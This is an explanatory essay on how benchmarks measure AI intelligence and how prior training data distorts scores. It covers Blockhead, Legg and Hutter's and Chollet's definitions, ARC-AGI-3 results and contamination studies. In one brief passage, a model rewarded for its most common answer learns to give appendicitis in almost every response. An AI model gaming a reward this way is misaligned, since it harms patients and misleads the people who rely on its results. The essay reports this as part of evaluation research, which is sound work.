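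These results avoid several biases in benchmark scores. A model can't have memorised the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved. It also can't succeed with an argument that merely looks right, because the proof-checking program Lean verifies every step. These proofs show that models can solve some very hard problems, but not how often they succeed, because the list includes only successes.

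A model can write correct formal proofs and still produce a cluttered chart. In formal mathematics, once people have agreed on the exact statement to be proved, a proof only has to pass the checker. A chart has to suit its readers, and no checker can fully test for that. A model can therefore be far better than nearly all people at one task and worse than an ordinary employee at another that looks much easier.

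### Why people can overrate a score and underrate the trend

A benchmark score can overstate how useful a model is today even while people underestimate how fast the model is improving. Both errors can arise because clients usually need a result that meets every important requirement, while many benchmarks give credit for each requirement separately.

Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

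| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the whole report is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who advertises the 90% score overstates the model's usefulness, since only about one report in eight is acceptable. But a manager who sees most of the reports fail and expects little change will also be wrong, because another 7 points on the benchmark would make more than half of them acceptable. Real failures tend to cluster on difficult tasks, so the change is usually less abrupt than in the table. Still, the rise in Remote Labor Index scores from 2.5% to about 16% shows that the share of usable work can increase quickly from a low level.

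The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI's tasks. A result that meets 65% of the requirements can still save an employee some work, but Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, so much of the saving comes only when a model is reliable enough to work unchecked. Hong and colleagues expect AI's economic effect to grow as more tasks pass that point, as the basic charts nearly have.

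## What different definitions of intelligence say about prior data

A model can get the same score through heavy practice or quick learning. The difference doesn't matter to a company that needs contracts translated, as long as the translations are good, but it may matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how intelligent the model is. Researchers have defined intelligence in several ways that treat practice very differently.

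Three imaginary systems help compare the definitions. The first is a lookup table that stores a good reply to every possible input up to a certain length. The second is an expert that does well at thousands of tasks because it trained on all of them, but it can no longer learn. The third is a learner that knows almost nothing but picks up a new task from a handful of examples.

### A table that could pass any test

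In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a machine like the table, now usually called Blockhead, to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined a large, clever team working for a very long time to write down an ideal reply to anything a judge might say. If the test has a fixed maximum length, the number of possible conversations is finite, so the team could in principle finish. The machine would then behave like an intelligent person throughout the test, although the team had done all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that philosophers generally agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent.

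One response is that nobody could build the table. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates its size for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, such conversations, and a 100-word reply takes about 1,300 bits to store. The table therefore needs about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of those conversations are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report that people can predict English so well that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information. A hundred words is roughly 600 characters, so there are about 2⁶⁰⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, plausible conversations of that length.

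Block's argument only requires the lookup table to be conceivable, so the size of the universe doesn't refute it. If the table would behave intelligently without being intelligent, then intelligence is more than behaviour. But the physical limit on the table's size is reassuring for anyone testing a real machine, because a machine that copes with long, open-ended conversation can't be relying on lookup alone.

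A lookup table could get full marks on a benchmark with fixed questions. For HumanEval, it would need only 164 entries, one for each problem. Millière and Buckner connect Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that looks up all its answers, with contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. They suggest starting by assuming that a language model is a Blockhead, then looking for evidence against it. They conclude that language models are more than Blockheads because they can blend patterns from their training data into new text, though they can also repeat long passages of that data.

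### Success across environments

Legg and Hutter reviewed many expert definitions and settled on intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weighted sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

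Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. An agent that earns 0.6 in each of the two simpler ones scores 0.45. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that tracks which actions have brought the most reward and usually repeats the best one.

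They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone expects 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, and 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Under these weights, running a hospital has almost no weight because it takes a very long program to describe. K also depends somewhat on the programming language, and nobody can compute it exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test.

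Block's look-up table would score highly under Legg and Hutter's definition. They reply to Block that they don't care whether an agent uses an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table", provided it succeeds. They also leave out how much computation an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

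Speed of learning affects the score, since an agent misses rewards while it learns what to do. For example, two equally simple environments might each have a left and a right button. In the first, the left button gives a reward of 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. In the second, the right button gives these rewards. An expert that always presses left earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. A learner that tries left and switches if nothing happens earns 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75. A broadly trained expert would do well wherever its habits happened to fit, but fail in many very simple environments it had never encountered.

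This definition does not penalize prior data. The formula applies to the agent as it is when it enters each environment, whether its knowledge came from a programmer, evolution or a trillion words of text. A learner that starts with useful knowledge scores higher than one that has to discover it.

### Learning efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill by adding training data or building knowledge into the system. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a program that was designed to play chess and can do nothing else.

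Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of what it started with, what experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Leaving aside the weights for how valuable each task is, a task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the total. Chollet defines the last three terms by the lengths of programs. Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains when it starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that is missing from the simplest program that handles the training examples. It is zero if the task involves nothing beyond those examples.

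Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If one has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, the task contributes 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.0. If the other has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5, the task contributes 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would give both systems the same score.

The table scores zero because every case it handles was known in advance and it has nothing to generalise. Chollet says the same of a program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every position. The expert also scores zero once its training ends, because it acquires no further skills, although the process that trained it may have been efficient. Chollet distinguishes the intelligence of the programmers who wrote a chess program from the program itself. The learner scores highest, even though it may be useless until it is taught something.

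Prior data can also reach a system through its developers. If a programmer studies 1,000 pictures and writes rules for classifying them, the program benefits from those pictures without having trained on any. Chollet therefore separates system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers. If the developers already know what kind of task to expect, held-out items test only system-centric generalisation.

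*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet's definition is also hard to apply in practice. Its shortest programs, like K in Legg and Hutter's definition, cannot be computed, and nobody knows how much of a modern model's training data is relevant to a given task.

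### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model of human intelligence, which places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and knowledge below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. They test an AI system with tasks based on those that psychologists give people, and combine the results into an AGI score from 0% to 100%.

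*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the results for systems of 2024 and 2025 as jagged. The systems did well in areas that depend on knowledge but had serious weaknesses in more basic abilities, particularly in storing long-term memories. The paper also criticises the definition for leaving unclear whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted.

The expert would have a similarly jagged profile. If it scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on storing memories, an ordinary average gives it 82%, which hides its inability to learn. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole, and calculates the score with a range of averages that penalise weaknesses to different degrees. The expert would score 72% with the geometric mean and 50% with the harmonic mean, so the penalty for being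 unable to learn depends on the choice of average.

The learner would score poorly until someone taught it, because the profile includes knowledge. The table would get full marks, and if its entries covered whole conversations, it would even seem to remember what the tester had said earlier.

Machines may be built to pass a particular test, a possibility psychologists can usually ignore when testing people. In the 1960s Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer, rather than the program, has solved the puzzles. Legg and Hutter likewise warn that a collection of special-purpose programs could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. If intelligence is defined as a profile of abilities, a system gets full credit for performance that comes from prior data unless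 the tests are new to both the system and its developers.

### Compression, and a defence of memory

Choi proposes a measure that explicitly penalises lookup tables:

intelligence density = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't make the other easier to describe. For the table of 100-word conversations, log₂ N is about 1,300 and C is about 10⁴⁰³, so the density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

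A method for multiplying has a higher density than a list of products. A list of the products of all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries of about 14 bits each, or about 140,000 bits in total, which gives a density of about 0.0001. Choi estimates that the method taught in schools, including the table of single-digit products, takes about 800 bits, which gives a density of 0.017 for the same problems. For numbers of 100 digits, the same 800 bits give a density of 0.83, while the list would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if the number of problems it can solve (N) keeps growing with the size of the problems while the number of bits it takes (C) stays fixed.

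The expert can therefore know many subjects. Choi puts language models in this category, since a fixed set of parameters can keep producing new text. Their density in any single subject is modest, because a system that covers many subjects has a long description, but that density keeps growing with the size of the problems. Density does not depend on how the system acquired its knowledge, so prior data are not part of the calculation. Choi leaves the acquisition of abilities to a separate theory of understanding, and a system gets no credit for learning quickly.

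The formula doesn't require outputs to be correct, a weakness that the multiplication example hides. A program that repeats the two numbers it receives can produce at least as many independent outputs as one that multiplies them, and its description is shorter, so its density is higher. Choi treats correctness separately and uses it to decide whether a system's capacity is directed at a particular subject. Without that condition, the measure can distinguish a method from a list but can't tell whether a program is doing arithmetic or only repeating its input.

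Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, has no objection to memory. Ng defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce further examples of it. To measure this, we choose a set of judges, which can be people or programs, and compare how they score the given examples and the system's outputs:

Δ = the largest difference between the two scores, over all the judges

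The system counts as intelligent about the concept, within a tolerance ε, if Δ is no greater than ε. In Ng's example, the concept is the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and a model counts as intelligent about it if the judges can't reliably tell the model's pictures from genuine ones.

Ng explicitly allows systems that rely on memorisation or exhaustive listing, and language models with fixed parameters. The table and the expert qualify, but the learner qualifies only for what it has already learned. Ng treats learning, which appears as a fall in Δ over time, as a separate dimension.

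However, the condition doesn't require the outputs to be new. A photocopier that returns the pictures it was given has a Δ of zero. Anyone who finds that result absurd has to require novelty too, and checking for it would mean finding out what the system had already seen.

| Definition | Giant table | Expert that can't learn | Fast learner that knows little | Effect of prior data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
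| Success across environments | High | High only where its habits fit | High | Raises the score |
| Learning efficiency | Zero | Zero after training | High | Lowers the score for a given skill |
| Profile of human abilities | High | High, with a gap for memory | Low until taught | Raises the score |
| Intelligence density | Almost zero | Modest, but grows with the size of the problems | No credit for speed | Only the finished system counts |
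| Fidelity to a concept | High | High | Low until taught | Only the outputs count |

### ARC-AGI-3

The main attempt to measure learning efficiency is a series of benchmarks that Chollet began in 2019 with puzzles made of coloured grids. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

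The designers tried to give people and machines the same starting point. The games rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, counting two as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate solutions to each combined. They keep 110 of the games private.

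The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs to complete each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested almost 500 members of the public and kept only games that at least two people had completed on their first attempt. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, which doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, and people completed the whole game in 145 of those attempts (42%). The baseline for each level is now the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a score of 100% is well above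 what an average person would get.

In March 2026, the best AI models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score in one of two harnesses. The table lists the percentage scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
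| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. At low effort, this change alone raised the score by about 80 points. The model could evidently work out the games, but it often lost track of its reasoning when it had to rely on notes.

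ARC Prize still reports the standard score because every company's model is tested through the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under those conditions. But people don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the harness that preserves reasoning gives a fairer comparison with them. It is also a better guide to the model's competence, since the standard score measures performance through one restrictive interface.

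In the maximum-effort run with preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim the model is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

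### What the count of actions leaves out

An action is a move that the player submits to the game. Reasoning, tool use and retries inside the model don't count, so a model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

The score doesn't account for experience gained in training either. In Chollet's formula, priors and experience both lower the result, but the number of actions reflects only the experience gained during the test. Two systems that finish a game in 50 actions get the same score, even if one has never seen a game and the other has practised on a million similar ones.

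Suppose a person and a model reach the same skill on a task, and the person gains 0.2 units of relevant experience during the test while the model gains 0.1. If we treat everything learned before the test as priors, the model is the more efficient learner only if its priors exceed the person's by less than 0.1 units. Nobody has measured the priors of either. People also bring experience that the test doesn't count, including a lifetime of handling objects and, for many, years of playing video games.

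The ARC Prize Foundation intends its official leaderboard for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, which rules out training on large numbers of imitation games. This is hard to enforce when developers keep their training data secret. The foundation believes that earlier editions of the benchmark lost some of their value through such training, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over.

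One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a puzzle from an earlier edition of the benchmark, the model wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games. The model probably didn't get its scores by copying known solutions, because the test games were private and designed to differ from the public ones. Practice on imitations is harder to rule out. In an early experiment, researchers built a harness around three public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on a further one. Preparation can therefore help with games the developers haven't seen, though not reliably. The rise from under 1% to over 60%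 in six months may have come partly from such practice and partly from a general improvement in reasoning.

### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns a game the first time it plays, but not whether the system is better at games a month later. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests for lasting improvement with puzzles from the first edition of ARC. A system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes back after a gap with a new grid, so the system can't reuse a stored answer. The penalty is one unit for each wrong answer and each worked example the system requests, and 16 units if it fails. At the end, the researchers stop the system from learning and test it on new grids for the same rules and on 100 rules it has never seen.

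The measure is how much the system saves compared with a copy whose memory is wiped before every puzzle. For Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, keeping its own notes produced no measurable saving on familiar rules. Storing the worked examples for each rule saved 37%, and storing a program for each rule saved 65%, but neither produced a measurable saving on new rules.

Changing the model's parameters worked better. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on new ones. Part of that gain came from the stronger model's knowledge, so the result doesn't show how well Qwen would learn by itself. A stronger model might also make better use of notes. With expert instructions for keeping notes, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% on familiar rules, but its 7% saving on new rules could have been due to chance.

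A language model with fixed parameters is therefore only partly like the imaginary expert. It can learn the rules of a game within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did, and notes can help it when it meets the same rules again. But in these experiments, notes did little to make a model better at learning something new.

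## Should a definition of intelligence correct for training data and test design?

Under Chollet's definition, the more relevant data a system needed to acquire a skill, the less credit it gets. Most rival definitions make no such deduction. The argument for making it has four premises:

1. We call systems intelligent partly to predict how they will do on new tasks.
2. Two systems can earn the same score after very different exposure to relevant data.
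3. Systems that differ in this way will do differently on new tasks.
4. A definition that ranks them as equal is therefore misleading.

Suppose two language models, Ash and Birch, each handle 80% of the insurance claims in a benchmark correctly. Ash trained on 100,000 similar claims and Birch on 1,000. On claims under a new kind of policy, Ash handles 40% correctly and Birch 70%. Anyone who took the equal benchmark scores as a sign of equal intelligence would have wrongly expected the models to do equally well on the new claims.

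### Users who only need familiar work

An insurer whose policies never change has no reason to prefer Birch. Ng's definition is meant to be universal, but it would suit such an insurer because it judges a system by its outputs for a given concept. By that standard, a machine that consistently translates better than a person is more intelligent at translation. In Ng's most striking example, homing pigeons trained for 15 to 30 days classified slides of breast tissue as cancerous or healthy with up to 95% accuracy, and pooling the answers of four pigeons gave an AUC of 0.99. A laboratory could use that skill without caring how the birds acquired it.

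Some researchers leave a system's inner workings out of the definition for a more practical reason. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) discusses Levels of AGI, a Google DeepMind framework that defines AGI by capabilities rather than processes because researchers have little insight into those inside many AI systems. The framework's creators say a later definition might include processes if researchers gain more insight into them.

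But someone who knows exactly what work a model will do needs only its success rate on that work, and doesn't need to call it intelligent. The word is useful for predicting performance on untested tasks, as when a government asks which jobs a model could take over next. Nobody would expect the pigeons to read an X-ray report. The first premise is only that we use "intelligent" partly for prediction, which seems right.

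### Can anyone count exposure fairly?

There is good evidence that models with the same score can differ in how much they were trained on material relevant to the test, and that a gap in scores can come almost entirely from such a difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' 19-point lead on school arithmetic almost vanished once every model was trained on the same practice material.

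Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar with a method that needs no separate training set. They first train a model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. They then have it answer each of the other benchmark questions 32 times and reward its most common answer to each, without using the answer key. In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B further trained for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models, the average lead almost disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent advantage.

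This experiment used the same base model that could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words, so some of the ability that the method brought out on that benchmark may have been recall. Leaks can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps were also small on average across a wider set of tests, including the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the model.

Lack of exposure can also hide a model's ability. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, one medical model's score rose from 69.4% to 86% after the same treatment. However, rewarding a model for its most common answer is risky because that answer can be wrong. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step with another model, it learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses.

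A critic can accept this argument and still object that nobody can count exposure fairly. Humans also have prior data, from evolution and schooling, and there is no agreed way to express it as a number of training examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the training data of most recent models are not public. Even if they were, someone would have to decide which data were relevant. A detective novel about insurance fraud might teach Ash something about claims, but it is hard to say how much.

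Researchers can partly avoid this problem by controlling exposure instead of counting it. One way is to equalize practice. Another is to train two copies of a model on different halves of the test tasks, so that every task is familiar to one copy and new to the other. *ALIAS* (2026) does this with models that write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how software should behave. The effect of exposure is the average difference in pass rates between the copy that saw a task and the copy that didn't. The researchers also test both copies with names in the tasks changed, which shows how much of the gain depends on the familiar wording.

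These methods require training the model, which outsiders often can't do with a commercial one, and no experiment can give a person and a machine the same learning history. The objection is therefore a serious problem for any definition that requires measuring total exposure, especially one meant to compare machines with people. It doesn't refute the second premise, because we can know that two systems were unequally prepared without knowing how much preparation either had.

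### How much of the work is new?

If a share n of an insurer's claims is new in kind, the two models' success rates are

Ash: 80% − 40n points

Birch: 80% − 10n points

Birch's lead over Ash is 30n percentage points, where n is the share of claims that are new. If half the claims are new, Birch handles 75% of all claims correctly and Ash handles 60%. If only 2% are new, the figures are 79.8% and 79.2%, a difference few insurers would notice. A developer can keep n small by training on more kinds of work, so broad training may leave few important tasks that are new.

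Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that n can never become negligible. In their view, human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed pattern, so past data can't guarantee future success. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They respond to critics who cite rising benchmark scores by pointing to contamination. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found memorised solutions and faulty tasks, which they take to show that the scores partly measured how developers had configured training.

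The faulty tasks don't help their case much, because many had tests that rejected correct work, which lowers scores. They also cite leading models' low scores on SWE-bench Pro at its release, but the best score on its public tasks more than tripled within eight months, and that benchmark has faults too. They are careful about the main inference, which they call "asymmetric" because the audits weaken the empirical case for general intelligence but don't provide an empirical case against its possibility.

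Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail tests built from continually renewed material because they can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. Models have since proved open conjectures, so novelty alone doesn't prevent them from solving a problem. Their argument could still be right about the open-ended situations they have in mind, which lack the fixed rules of mathematics.

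The third premise also needs correcting, because more exposure does not always mean worse performance on new tasks. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the behaviour of language models comes partly from internal representations and not only from memorised look-up. A representation in this sense carries information about something, and the system uses that information to behave reliably as conditions vary, much as a traveller with a street map, unlike one who has memorised a single route, can find another way when a road closes. If Ash's 100,000 claims had taught it how insurance works, it might have handled the new policy better than Birch. The amount of exposure doesn't show whether a system has formed such representations or only memorised answers.

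Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much unequal preparation interferes with prediction. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after training each model on practice material for the benchmark in question. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

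The average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average went from ranking about 76% of model pairs in the same order to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This is strong evidence that a score on one test predicts results on another less well when models are unequally prepared. It is weaker evidence for the third premise as stated, because the models had also practised for the second test. The rankings predict how well models will do after preparation, but an insurer who has to process new claims tomorrow wants to know how well they will do without it. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready for use. A defensible version of the premise is that systems with unequal exposure may perform differently on new tasks, and that equal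 scores would not reveal the difference.

### The thermometer objection

Researchers should respond to biased benchmarks by designing better ones and keep the definition of intelligence the same. Similarly, a thermometer in direct sunlight may read 31°C when the air is at 22°C, and the remedy is to move it into the shade, not to redefine temperature.

This objection fits well with the account of measurement in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). The paper argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this account, the attribute doesn't depend on the test, so a bad test can't change it.

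The physicist Percy Bridgman took nearly the opposite view in 1927. He wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). If he was right, each new intelligence test defines a new concept of intelligence. Wilson's *A Note on Operationism* describes a familiar problem with such views. Mercury thermometers don't work everywhere, so scientists introduced platinum ones that measure electrical resistance. Read strictly, such views imply that the two instruments measure different concepts, yet everyone takes both to measure temperature.

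The comparison with temperature makes the objection look stronger than it is. Physics explains temperature by the motion of molecules, which gives scientists a reason, independent of any one thermometer, for saying which reading is wrong. Intelligence has no theory as well established, so choosing which tasks belong in a test partly settles what we mean by "intelligence". The objection is strongest for plain faults in a test, such as wrong answers in the answer key.

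We can separate the effects of test design from those of training data by asking whether fixing the problem would change the system or only its score. Suppose 10% of the answer key in the claims benchmark is wrong, and neither model ever gives one of the wrong answers. Correcting the key raises both scores from 80% to about 89% without changing either model. Retraining Ash on only 1,000 claims, however, would produce a different model. Wrong keys, awkward answer formats and lenient graders are flaws in the test, so a definition of intelligence doesn't need to mention them, just as a definition of temperature doesn't need to mention that sunlight can skew a thermometer. A definition could include exposure, which is part of the system's history, in the way that calling a driver experienced refers to their past driving.

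Leaked questions involve both training data and test design. The model saw the questions in training, but that raises its score only because the test contains them. Replacing them on the test removes the bias without changing the model, so leaks also call for a better test.

It is harder to separate the system from the test when the system uses tools. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence belongs to agents in contexts. Its example is Otto, who can find his way without his notebook but does it better with it. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning could likewise count as part of the system or part of the test. If every small change of context creates a new bearer of intelligence, comparison becomes impossible, so the paper proposes holding some features fixed and letting others vary. Evaluators can do this by stating which tools belong to the system.

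The thermometer objection does not account for the difference between Ash and Birch. They would still get equal scores on a perfect benchmark of familiar claims, and those scores would be correct. Their scores would differ on a benchmark of new claims, but someone first has to decide that success on new claims is part of what "intelligence" means, and improving the benchmark's accuracy doesn't settle that.

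### Putting exposure into the definition

Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a definition based on learning efficiency removes the "unfair advantage" large companies get from having the most training data, on which results depend heavily. Such a definition also directs attention to how a system learns, and Chen expects it to encourage better designs from researchers who can't compete on data.

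Chen nevertheless rejects the definition. Studies suggest that children learn better than adults, so by that measure human intelligence would decline with age, which is not how people use the word. Machines can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of items, which would make them far more intelligent than people. Learning speed also changes. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes at the end, and the definition doesn't settle which is more intelligent. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

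The point about memorising depends on measuring efficiency in time. Chollet measures it in information instead, and a machine that learns quickly may still need far more examples than a person. But having to choose a unit is itself a problem, because the choice can change which model ranks higher. If we divide each model's score by the number of claims it trained on, Birch comes out 100 times as intelligent as Ash, since their scores are the same and Ash trained on 100 times as many claims. If we divide by the logarithm of that number (5 for Ash and 3 for Birch), Birch leads by a factor of only 1.7. If Birch's benchmark score were 45%, the first method would still put it far ahead, while the second would put Ash slightly ahead, at 0.16 to 0.15.

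Both methods also conflict with the first premise. Suppose Birch trains on 99,000 more claims of many kinds, its benchmark score rises to 90%, and its success on new policies rises from 70% to 85%. Both ratios fall, so Birch counts as less intelligent by both methods although it now handles unfamiliar work better. Chollet's formula is more refined because it also credits how far a system had to generalise, but it too gives less credit for a skill as priors and experience grow. If the word is meant to predict success on new tasks, a penalty for exposure can lower the rating of a system that has become better at them. Someone comparing training methods might still want the penalty, since a method that needs less data is usually cheaper.

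### Reporting exposure beside the score

A less drastic remedy is to keep the definition unchanged and report exposure next to the result. Ash's entry would read "80%, after 100,000 similar claims" and Birch's "80%, after 1,000". This requires no formula to combine the two numbers, and readers who don't care about exposure can ignore it.

An insurer reading the entry would learn not to assume that the models are interchangeable, but couldn't tell which will do better on a new policy, because Ash might have learned something general from its extra claims. Developers would also have to disclose data that they now keep secret. If they won't, an evaluator with access to the models could publish each model's scores before and after equal practice. Those scores would show how far a lead depends on preparation, without anyone having to count the training data.

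### Several notions instead of one

Rudolf Carnap faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". According to Chen, Carnap found that some people arguing about its definition meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. Carnap gave the two concepts separate names and held that no broader concept covers both.

Ng similarly distinguishes synchronic capability, which is how well a system handles its present range of concepts, from diachronic capability, which is how well it can move to a new range. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. Chollet's measure concerns diachronic capability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes evaluating systems across a range of cognitive abilities. This would distinguish Ash from Birch only if those abilities included coping with something new.

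*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how much can depend on the choice of definition. It considers the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it judges that claim under five families of definition and under the position that no single definition is available.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
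|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can be true, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human workers | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth | Only "Emerging" AGI |
| Matching an educated adult across all abilities | Not met, because of weaknesses such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not met |
| No single definition | Declines to give a verdict |

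The paper also rates each family on five criteria, including whether it provides a clear test, requires breadth and keeps its rules stable. Matching an educated adult and learning efficiency tie for the best ratings, each with "high" on three criteria. Performance on tasks rates worst of the five families, partly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks.

A defender of the claim can reply that requiring a human-like memory or skill at odd puzzles is too strict a test for a system that can already do most of an educated adult's job. The paper grants that this reply has force and treats it as an argument about which definition should have authority. It asks people to make that argument openly and disclose what they stand to gain. Its separate audit therefore records who wrote a definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies success and who can change the rules.

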